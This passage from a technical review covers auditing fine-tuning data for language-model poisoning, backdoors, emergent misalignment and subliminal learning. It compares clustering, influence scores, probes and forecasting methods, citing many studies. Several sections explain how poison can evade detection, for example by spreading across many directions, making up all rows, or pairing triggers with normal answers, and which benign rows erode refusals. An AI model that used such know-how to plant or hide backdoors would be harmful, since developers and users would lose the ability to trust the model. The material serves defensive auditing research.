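If every row is poisoned, there is no poisoned minority to find. In the covariance formula, *e*(1 − *e*) is zero, so the poison shifts the average of the whole dataset without adding any variance. The clusters will reflect ordinary subjects, and only a comparison with outside data could reveal the shift. All four of the older methods failed to stop the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, where every row was poisoned. If more than half of the rows are poisoned, but not all, a rule that treats the smaller cluster as poisoned will delete clean rows and make the dataset worse.

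Poison can also be as varied as the clean data. Suppose the 5% of poisoned rows form four equal groups, displaced in four directions at right angles. Each direction then gets only about a quarter of the added variance, and the displacement has to exceed 5.6 standard deviations instead of 2.9. An auditor might see several slightly elevated directions instead of the one strong direction a single trigger would produce. With enough variety, no direction stands out, and the scores show no separate group at the high end. Code with many different security flaws could produce this result even though all the rows teach the same bad habit.

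A poisoner can also try to create such an overlap. Gao and colleagues describe an attack that adds rows that pair the trigger with a normal answer, which makes the trigger a weaker sign of poison. This attack evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE in earlier work. In Gao and colleagues' own test of the attack, Telltale detected 95.3% of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 2.0%.

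Clustering can also flag clean data, because harmless subtopics form clusters too. A harmless set of recipes that makes up 5% of the data and has a displacement of 6 adds as much variance as poison with the same share and displacement. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means always returns the requested number of clusters, whether or not the data contains poison. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means in their method, the method flagged 51% of a clean image dataset, compared with 1.2% with DBSCAN.

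Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggested two quick ways to tell clean clusters from poisoned ones, but neither is reliable. The first is relative size, since clean classes in their tests tended to split roughly in half, although some split 70 to 30. The second is the silhouette score, which is near 1 if examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one, and near 0 if the clusters overlap. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but a poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found more overlap between clean and poisoned scores, with many clean sets scoring higher than sets with backdoor examples.

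RFTC could mistake refusals in fine-tuning data for poison. Refusals often use nearly the same wording, so they form a tight cluster, and they would differ from the answers of a reference model that complies. Deleting them might weaken the fine-tuned model's safeguards.

The remaining possibility is that the representation doesn't contain the signal. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both did poorly on raw images but well on the activations of a network that had learned to detect the trigger from the poisoned data. A general-purpose text representation hasn't been trained on the poisoned data, so it may place two rows close together because both are about cooking, even if only one contains the trigger. It is also unlikely to capture the owl-loving teacher's influence on a list of numbers. A trial fine-tune gives the auditor representations from a model that may have learned the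 harmful pattern.

This failure is hard to notice because the output looks the same as for a clean dataset. An auditor can check for it by adding rows with a known, harmless quirk to a copy of the data and seeing whether the method finds them. If the method misses these rows, the auditor has little reason to trust a negative result. Even a method that finds them may still miss patterns that differ from the quirk.

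### What to do with a cluster

The auditor should first read a random sample of the cluster alongside a sample from the rest of the dataset. Word lists can help if the cluster is large. In the film review test, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues extracted the main topics of the two groups labelled negative. The topics of the larger group, with 4,798 reviews, included words like "bad" and "dull". Those of the smaller group, with 479, included the invented signature, "good" and "fun", which made the false labels obvious.

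It also helps to check where the rows came from and what their prompts have in common. A cluster containing only recipes from a cooking site has an innocent explanation. Rows on unrelated subjects that come from one supplier or share an odd phrase are more suspicious.

A check that takes more compute is to train a model without the cluster and see how it classifies the removed examples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues divide the number that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. Legitimate examples should mostly get their original label, because the rest of the data supports it. In their tests, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, a much better separation than cluster size or silhouette scores gave.

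Language models have no labels to compare, but an auditor could train one model without the cluster and another without an equal number of randomly chosen rows. If a harmful behaviour disappears only when the cluster is missing, the cluster probably contributes to it. Higher error on the removed rows is much weaker evidence, since a model trained without harmless rows such as recipes will also be worse at predicting them.

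If the evidence points to poison, the auditor can delete the rows or correct them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave poisoned images of handwritten digits their true labels and continued training for 14 epochs, whereas training from scratch took 80. Error rates fell from 31–35% to 1.6% or less. With text, the auditor could keep the prompts and rewrite the answers, but this is only safe if the auditor knows what was wrong with the original answers. After deleting or correcting rows, the auditor needs to train and test the model again.

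## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples with influence scores

An auditor can test a suspicious cluster by retraining the model without it, but repeating this for every row would take far too much compute. An influence score estimates, without retraining, how much a particular behaviour would change if one row were removed or given less weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the method to robust statistics in the 1970s. Unlike clustering, an influence score can pick out a row that resembles all the others, because the score depends on the row's effect on the model.

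### The formula

Let *N* be the number of training rows and ℓ(*z*) the trained model's loss on row *z*, which is the prediction error that training tries to reduce. Let φ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer to a test question. The influence score of row *z* is

*I*(*z*) = −(1/*N*) ∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

The last factor, ∇ℓ(*z*), is the row's gradient, which gives the rate at which its loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Training on the row pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, so the formula has a minus sign. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how strongly the whole dataset resists changes to the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts the row's push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. The query gradient, ∇φ, then converts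 this change into a change in the behaviour. A positive score means that the row promotes the behaviour and that removing it should lower φ by about *I*(*z*).

The formula follows from what happens at the end of training, when the average loss is at a minimum and its gradient is zero. Giving row *z* a little extra weight ε adds ε∇ℓ(*z*) to that gradient. To bring it back to zero, the parameters have to move by Δ, where *H*Δ + ε∇ℓ(*z*) = 0, so Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*). The behaviour changes by ∇φᵀΔ. Each row has a weight of 1/*N*, so removing it means setting ε to −1/*N*.

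This example uses an invented model with two parameters and three training rows. The curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. φ rises by 1 for each unit increase in either parameter, so the query gradient is (1, 1). The last column shows how much φ actually falls when the model trains without that row, assuming every row's loss is quadratic with this same curvature.

| Row | Gradient | Score without curvature or 1/*N* | Influence score | Actual effect |
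|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 0) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | (0, −2) | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | (4, 2) | −6 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

Row A's gradient is twice as large as row B's, but the loss has four times the curvature along the parameter that A affects, so B has twice the influence. The three scores add up to zero because the rows' gradients cancel at the minimum. A score is therefore not a share of the behaviour, and a dataset's total does not show whether the dataset is harmful. The estimates are too small because the loss has less curvature once a row is removed. In this example the actual effect is *N*/(*N* − 1) times the estimate, a negligible difference for one row out of 10,000.

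### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 49 billion billion entries. A common approximation is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Anthropic used in 2023 to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately. It builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, then corrects the strength of the curvature along each resulting direction. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a full curvature matrix with about 280 trillion entries, whereas the two smaller matrices have 34 million between them. People also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature because otherwise the inverse may not exist.

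Gradient similarity takes even less compute because it leaves out the curvature and compares only the two gradients. In the example, it would wrongly rank A above B. Many versions also ignore the gradients' lengths, and these would score A and B equally, at 0.71. If a model takes one small training step on row *z*, its loss on another text *z*′ falls by approximately η∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ∇ℓ(*z*′), where η is the step size. Gradient similarity therefore estimates the effect of one training step on a row, rather than how the final model would differ without that row.

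Other shortcuts reduce the computation needed for the gradients. *Follow the Gradient* computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and compresses each one to 64 numbers per layer. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, this took about an hour on eight H100 processors for all 939,343 rows of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients with respect to the model's representations instead of its parameters.

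### Finding rows that carry a trigger

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2026) looked for poisoned rows in a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000. Li had poisoned 1,000 rows by replacing people's names with a trigger phrase and changing the label to "positive". After fine-tuning on this dataset, T5-small, a very small Google model, classified texts as positive more often in several tasks.

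A high score alone doesn't make a row suspicious, because some clean rows also have a strong influence. Li therefore computed each row's average influence on a set of test texts, added negating words to reverse the texts' meaning, and computed the influence again. The influence of a row that teaches the model about sentiment should also reverse, while a row that teaches it to answer "positive" whenever the trigger appears should keep the same strong influence.

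This procedure flagged 653 rows, of which only 23 were poisoned, for a detection rate of 2.3% and a false positive rate of 1.3%. Among the flagged rows, 3.5% were poisoned, compared with 2% in the whole pool. Using the 100 test texts with the most trigger words helped Li get even this modest result, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't select texts this way.

Combining six changes to the test texts, including paraphrases and reordered clauses, worked much better on a separate dataset of 1,000 rows, 3.3% of them poisoned. When Li flagged the rows whose influence varied most across the six changes, the method detected every poisoned row, and 66% of the flagged rows were poisoned. A stricter rule, which required several kinds of change to agree, detected 91% with no false alarms. However, these figures are based on only about 33 poisoned rows, and the 95% accuracy that Li reports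 for the stricter rule is inconsistent with them, since they imply 99.7%. The calculation took up to four hours on one A100 processor, so at the same speed the pool of 50,000 would take about 200 hours. After Li removed 50 flagged rows and retrained the model, its share of positive answers returned to about the level of a model trained on clean data.

Li also poisoned 1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with a trigger and a fixed false answer, then trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on them. Six of the ten most suspicious rows were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Retraining without those 100 rows still eliminated the false answer and did not reduce accuracy. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 poisoned ones must have remained. A list of mostly clean rows can evidently include enough of the important poisoned ones to stop an attack, although removing 100 random rows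 would have been a useful comparison. On TinyLlama-1.1B, with 5% of rows poisoned, a simple threshold on the scores flagged every poisoned row. But only 5.9% of the flagged rows were poisoned, so the threshold must have flagged about 85% of the dataset.

### Finding benign rows that weaken refusals

A wrong label at least gives a careful reader something to notice. Ordinary rows that weaken refusals don't, and He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, were early in using gradients to find them. They started from ten harmful requests, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and averaged the gradients for each kind of answer. They then scored every row of Alpaca and Dolly by

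⟨*g*(*z*), *g*_harm⟩ − ⟨*g*(*z*), *g*_safe⟩,

where *g*(*z*) is the row's gradient over the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. A row scores highly if it pushes the model towards the harmful answers more than towards the safe ones.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring rows of Alpaca, after excluding anything explicitly harmful, led it to comply with 66.5% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random rows and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Choosing rows by their representations instead of their gradients gave 71.0% on Alpaca but was less consistent, with 31.8% on Dolly against 53.3% for gradients. The safe answers, which enter the score through its second term, were essential. Without that term, the lowest-ranked rows of Alpaca led to 53.1% compliance, slightly more than the highest-ranked ones. With it, the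 lowest-ranked rows led to 3.8%.

Many of the selected rows were lists or mathematics problems. This pattern has not held up well as a rule for auditors, since mathematics problems mostly left refusals intact in later tests on eight newer models. The experiment also shows only that 100 selected rows are enough to cause damage when a model trains on nothing else. Testing whether they cause the damage in a full dataset requires removing them and retraining.

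*Follow the Gradient* reports such a test. The researchers compared every row of Tülu 3's data with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public collection, removed the 20% of rows whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests when an automated attack appended optimised text to them.

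| Model | All data | 20% removed by an AI judge of content | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge barely helped, as expected if the responsible rows look harmless. The ranking was computed from the smallest Qwen model's gradients and transferred to other model families. But each model remained at least three quarters as vulnerable as before, even with a fifth of its training data removed. The removed rows included disproportionately many arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run Python code, though nobody has tested whether those features cause the damage.

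### Using probes instead of gradients

A single harmful answer can be a poor query because the training examples that most affect it may share its wording or subject rather than its harmfulness. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a probe, a direction *v* in the model's representations that stands for a trait such as being evil. The behaviour φ is then the strength of the representation along *v*.

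They also derive a much simpler score from the influence formula. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the parameters, the query gradient is *J*ᵀ*v*. Leaving out the curvature, as gradient similarity does, gives a product that contains *J* twice, once for the test text and once for the training row. Treating the product of these two matrices as the identity leaves only *v* and the training row's gradient with respect to its representation. The last and crudest step replaces this gradient with the row's representation *a*(*z*), which gives the score *v*ᵀ*a*(*z*). Persona-vector scores keep slightly more of the gradient's information because they subtract the representation of the model's own answer.

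Scoring 1,000 rows took 57 seconds with the simplest score and 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. The simplest score worked well when the training data resembled the harmful behaviour, as with misaligned opinions. It sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, which are less directly linked to an evil persona. The gradient-based scores still worked on those problems.

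In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a problem that arose unintentionally in Ai2's open model OLMo 2 7B. After training on preference data, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included an instruction about length or format. The researchers collected 150 such prompts. For each one, they subtracted the representation of the earlier refusal from that of the later harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a probe. For every row of the preference data, they subtracted the representation of the rejected reply from that of the preferred one, and ranked the rows by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction.

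Removing the 30,000 rows that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. This was a larger reduction than an AI judge or a gradient method achieved, and it did not lower scores on tests of mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those rows instead reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. When the fewest rows were removed, the judge and the gradient method did better than the probe.

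Scoring the dataset took 12 H100-hours, or about $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, for which the researchers sampled 100 answers from each version of the model to each of 8,000 candidate prompts, with and without the extra instruction. The probe therefore saves money mainly for an auditor who already has suitable examples of the behaviour. In the highest-ranked rows, the preferred reply complied with an explicit request that the rejected reply had refused. A reader who compared the two could have seen the problem, so the method was useful for finding those rows among hundreds of thousands.

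### Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

Influence scores can show that some rows matter more than others even when every row in a dataset has the same kind of flaw. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 rows of bad career advice, and this training made about 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. For the query, they sampled ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model and had a judge score them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question, which cancels whatever good and bad answers have in common, such as being written in English.

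Removing the most influential 20% of rows lowered the share of misaligned answers to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it. The researchers repeated each run with 12 combinations of starting values and row order, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity. But removing the most influential rows failed to clean the dataset, since many answers were still misaligned, and training on only the least influential rows also produced a misaligned model.

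The ranking also depends on the model. Rank correlations between scores from different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Where possible, an auditor should therefore compute the scores on the model the developer intends to train.

*Follow the Gradient* measured how well gradient similarity to a model's misaligned answers separated 6,000 rows of the insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment from 6,000 rows of secure code. The AUROC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, both already misaligned by the insecure code. The Mistral result is impressive because the misaligned answers had nothing to do with programming. But it may be partly an artefact, because the insecure and secure rows have mostly different prompts,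 which could affect the gradients.

A mixed dataset is a better test of cleaning. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, combined 6,000 rows of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each of several methods to pick 6,000 rows to remove, and retrained the model each time.

| How they chose the 6,000 rows | Share of risky rows removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
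|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in representations during training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge reading each row | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC was hardly better than chance at reducing misalignment, even though it removed more of the risky rows than the representation-based method did. Paulo and colleagues had more success with EK-FAC on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.9998 for a content classifier, yet removing rows by its scores changed misalignment at least as much as removing them by the classifier's. The two experiments used different queries, which might explain why their results disagree. In both, an ordinary reader could identify the bad advice almost perfectly from the rows, so finding it did not require influence scores.

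Subliminal learning is harder to trace because reading the rows doesn't help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gave some teacher models a favourite animal through a written instruction, and others through a steering vector, a fixed vector representing the animal that was added to their representations while they wrote lists of numbers. The researchers then averaged the original model's gradients over each teacher's lists. For steered teachers, the average gradient pointed measurably towards the right animal's vector in Gemma 2B, and more weakly in Llama-3.1-8B. For instructed teachers, which are the usual kind, the gradients were not useful in either model, although students trained on their lists did acquire the preference.

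### When the influence is spread over many rows

Most of these methods produce a ranked list, which can miss harm spread thinly across many examples. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 rows are poisoned, and each has an influence of 0.002 on a harmful behaviour, for a total of 2.0. If the scores of the 9,000 clean rows vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 100 of them will score above 0.045 by chance, so the top 100 will contain no poisoned rows. A random poisoned row would outrank a random clean one only about 54% of the time.

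Adding up the influence scores of a group of rows can reveal poisoned rows that don't stand out in the ranking, provided the auditor knows which rows to add up. A random group of 1,000 clean rows would typically have a total within about 0.6 of zero, so a total of 2.0 would stand out. The auditor can try grouping rows by supplier, by the model that wrote them, by prompt template, or by the clusters from an earlier step of the audit. Testing many groups again requires the Bonferroni correction. If the poisoned rows are scattered evenly across all the groups, no total will stand out.

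Group scores have been useful on real data. Twenty language models wrote the replies in OLMo 2's preference data. When Goodfire removed everything from the four most problematic models, the harmful behaviour fell by 84%, more than it did after removing the 30,000 highest-ranked rows. Kowal and colleagues grouped rows by the sparse-autoencoder features active in them and added up the influence for each feature. For a model trained on misaligned opinions, the most influential features concerned subjects such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. An auditor can learn more from these subjects than from a list of row numbers.

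Rosser and Lee studied habits with no obvious source. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 rows of its developer's data and measured seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the rows with EK-FAC, probes, representations and an AI judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For almost every behaviour, this reduced it no more than removing random rows did. Only about 0.2% of the rows told users that their feelings were valid, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often. The clear exception was refusal, which removing the top-ranked rows did reduce.

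One explanation is that thousands of rows each contribute a little, as in the invented example. Rosser and Lee think it more likely that the model had already learned these habits as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any conversational data brings out that persona. Training on only coding problems produced most of the same behaviours, and deleting all the bold formatting from the training rows did not reduce the model's use of bold. If they are right, there are no particular responsible rows for an influence method to find. Their training runs used only about 1% of the full dataset, so larger ones might behave differently. Still, an auditor who removes the highest-scoring rows should compare the result with that of removing the same number at random.

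### Why single scores may not add up

Adding up scores assumes that each row's effect is independent of the others. This holds for the very small changes that the formula describes, but removing a thousand rows may not be a small change.

The sum works surprisingly well for simple models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues retrained linear classifiers after removing groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. The three-row example shows one reason for the underestimate. If all rows have the same curvature, removing a share α of them has 1/(1 − α) times the estimated effect, or 1.33 times for a quarter of the data. This error does not change the order of groups of equal size. Koh and colleagues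 also constructed cases in which the correlation disappears, and they did not test neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported preliminary tests on neural networks, in which the estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for larger ones.

When a behaviour is close to its maximum, the sum of the scores for single rows can be far too low an estimate of the effect of removing them all. Suppose that 1,000 poisoned rows each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, raising the total from −5 to 5. The probability of the harmful answer rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. Removing one poisoned row then lowers it by only 0.007 percentage points, because the other 999 keep the log-odds at 4.99. A thousand such scores add up to about 7 points, while removing all the rows lowers the probability by nearly 99. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via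 Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that in a setting of this kind the effect of a group can be exponentially larger than the sum of the single effects. It also shows that the sum is adequate when the query measures the margin, here the log-odds, instead of the probability, which is an easy change for an auditor to make.

Rows can also overlap or reinforce each other in ways that no choice of scale will fix. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of rows. Let *u*(*z*) = *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*), let *u*_S be the sum of these over the group *S*, and let *K* be the matrix of second derivatives of φ. Removing the group changes the behaviour by approximately

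(1/*N*) ∇φᵀ*u*_S + (1/(2*N*²)) *u*_Sᵀ*K* *u*_S.

The first term is the usual sum with its sign reversed, because it describes removal. The second contains a contribution *u*(*z*)ᵀ*K* *u*(*z*′) from every pair of rows. For similar rows, the first term grows in proportion to the size of the group and the second in proportion to the square of that size, so a correction that is negligible for one row can matter a great deal for a thousand.

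This correction improved the rank correlation with actual retraining by up to 0.67 in tests on groups of similar examples, across six combinations of small models and datasets. Heo and colleagues also used the single and corrected scores to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction rows for training Llama-3.1-8B on each of seven tasks. The average result was 57.3 for rows with the highest single scores, 63.0 for random rows and 66.9 for rows chosen by corrected scores. This test looked for useful rows rather than harmful ones, but the redundancy among high-scoring rows would mislead an auditor in the same way. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) similarly finds that greedy methods based on single scores can fail to identify the group whose removal has the largest effect.

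Influence scores can also fail to distinguish poisoned rows from clean rows that activate the poison. In the regression for the German backdoor, with 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean lists, adding one clean list strengthens the backdoor almost exactly as much as adding one poisoned list, so their influence scores would be nearly the same.

### The behaviour has to come first

Every influence score depends on φ, so the auditor must already have a behaviour in mind. Sometimes this is easy. OpenAI staff investigating why their models kept mentioning goblins had plenty of examples to use as a query, and He et al. needed only ten harmful requests, with two answers each, to query for weakened refusals. A developer who worries about harm but has no particular suspicion can reasonably start with a general collection of unsafe answers.

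A hidden behaviour is much harder to trace. If a model misbehaves only when a trigger is present, scores computed from a query without the trigger will identify the rows that affect some other behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably would not have recognised the signal in the number lists without already having the right animal's vector to compare it with.

Goodfire has tried to relax this requirement by comparing the model before and after training on many ordinary user prompts. For each prompt, they compute how the representation of the answer changed, match these changes against the differences between preferred and rejected replies in the training data, and cluster the results. One pair of clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, and others reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings. The auditor doesn't have to name a behaviour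 in advance, but the sampled prompts must happen to trigger it. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the clusters alone would have led them to the combination of harmful requests and format instructions they had studied.

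## Predicting from the data what training will do

Auditors use most influence scores to explain behaviour that a model has already learned. An auditor who has the dataset and the starting model can instead forecast behaviour before any training on that data. Forecasting can make a trial fine-tune unnecessary, and it avoids creating a harmful model just to find out that the data is bad. Some forecasting methods measure how the starting model represents the training answers, and others have a language model read those answers.

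### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a probe, or direction in a model's representations, for a character trait such as flattering users. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. To find the vector for a trait, the auditor writes one prompt that brings the trait out and another that suppresses it, then collects the model's answers under both. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass a threshold on both scores are used. The vector is the average representation of the answers that show the trait minus the average for those that don't. *PERSONA* (2026) builds a library of vectors this way, keeping each trait's vector from the model layer where it works best.

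To forecast the effect of a dataset, the auditor compares its answers with the ones the starting model would have given anyway. Let *v* be the persona vector, *x* a training prompt, *y* the answer in the dataset and *y*′ the model's own answer. Kowal and colleagues give the score, called the projection difference, as

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *a* is the model's representation of the prompt and answer together. If the average over all rows is well above zero, training should strengthen the trait.

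Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because an answer's subject can raise its score on a trait. Suppose that answers in a dataset about crime novels average 3.0 along the "evil" direction because they discuss murder, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 2.9. The model has little to learn from these rows. In a dataset of replies to customer complaints, the figures might be 1.0 and 0.2. These replies look less evil than the crime discussions, but they differ more from what the model already does, so training on them should change it more. In Kowal and colleagues' test, generating the model's own answers made scoring take about two and a half times as long.

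*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that reviews this research, reports that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. The link also seems to be causal, since adding the vector to a running model induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring rows from half-harmful datasets and retrained. In many settings, choosing rows by projection difference worked about as well as choosing them by influence functions. This is good evidence that the score ranks rows usefully, but it doesn't show how large a change to expect from a given average score.

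One direction may also not be enough to represent a trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while the model played different characters, and found that the model encoded a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on the character. A vector from the default assistant could therefore be less reliable for training rows that contain role play or unusual system prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that no general misalignment direction transfers between models with emergent misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the shared representation that Soligo and colleagues found. If the result holds up, the auditor would need a new direction for each kind of dataset, which would make the method much less useful.

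The same paper includes a forecast that doesn't need a trait direction. The researchers averaged the starting model's representations of the training data and measured how far each test question was from this average. Questions closer to it drew more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly proposes that a behaviour spreads more to test questions that the starting model represents more like the training prompts. The distance helps an auditor choose test questions, but it can't show whether a dataset is harmful, since every dataset has an average and some questions close to it. The forecast also fits the finding that models trained on insecure code meant for teaching misbehaved mainly when the questions looked like class material.

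### Adding the data's average to a running model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to simulate the effect of training without a persona vector. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), runs every training row through the starting model and averages the representations of the last token at each layer. It then asks the model test questions while adding this average to its representations:

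new representation = old representation + α × average of the training data.

The number α sets the strength of the simulation. If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal more often than before, MDF predicts that training will have the same effect.

The main test used data in the style of subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the United Kingdom wrote answers about other things. People and language models then screened out any answers that seemed related to what the teacher was told to love. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

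| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close to the actual rates. For Reagan, the forecast correctly predicts an increase, but only about a seventh of the actual one. The forecast for pandas on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was also much too low, at 23.2% compared with an actual rate of 63.4%. GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets, even though its prompt explained subliminal learning and named the bias to look for, so MDF evidently detects something that reading the data does not reveal.

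MDF forecast that the model would name New York more often after training on the biased data, but the rate fell 72 percentage points from 75.8%. Training on ordinary data without the bias lowered the rate to 0.8%, so nearly all of the fall came from fine-tuning in general. The biased data made the model name New York slightly more often than the ordinary data did. MDF adds something to the model but doesn't simulate what training takes away. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that preferences moved during training on neutral data, and that initially strong preferences moved more. But the fitted slope would add only about 6 percentage points of typical fluctuation for a preference that starts at 75.8%, so this pattern doesn't explain the 72-point fall.

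Even the good forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. The best value differs between models and tasks, and an auditor who hasn't trained the model can't know which value will give an accurate forecast. With an average of 32 Reagan rows, the forecast was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the text starts to become repetitive and nonsensical. Wang and colleagues also set a forecast to zero if it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks.

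Their safety test checks whether the average contains what training would teach. The original Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of adversarial prompts. Adding the average of some harmless instructions about safety topics, at α = 2, raised this to 47.25%, but subtracting the same average raised it to 48.0%. If the average contained a push towards unsafe answers, subtracting it should have lowered the rate, so the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. The average of harmless instructions on other topics gave a more convincing result, 52.1% when added and 40.35% when subtracted. But these two datasets had the highest forecasts of the four in the test and the smallest increases after real training, to 41.85% and 44.85%. Secure code produced the largest increase, to 47.85%.

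Every row in the four bias datasets came from the biased teacher, which is why averaging just four of the 8,747 rows could raise the Reagan forecast to 15.6%. In a mixture with 5% poisoned rows, the poison would contribute a twentieth as much to the average. Increasing α twentyfold to compensate would also amplify the clean rows' contribution and destroy the model's ability to write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it to future work.

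The time saved is modest at this scale. Forecasting the panda preference took 449 seconds on one A100 processor, and training the model took 2,519 seconds, or 42 minutes. An auditor would usually do better to spend the extra half hour on a trial fine-tune. Forecasting could become the better choice for much larger models, or for a developer who wants to screen hundreds of datasets.

### Forecasts from preference data

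Preference data is easier to forecast from because each row contains a contrast. The comparison of sparse-autoencoder features by Bhalla and colleagues, which predicted what Llama-3.1-8B would learn from the Dolci dataset, relies on a standard result about this kind of training. Let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward for that reply, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best achievable model is then

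π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

If the reward is a sum of contributions from concepts such as politeness, length and refusal, the exponential turns the sum into a product, so each concept multiplies the probability of the replies that show it by its own factor. With β = 0.1, a concept that adds 0.05 to the reward makes those replies about 1.65 times as likely relative to others. Training should therefore make the model do more of whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones, including things nobody meant to reward.

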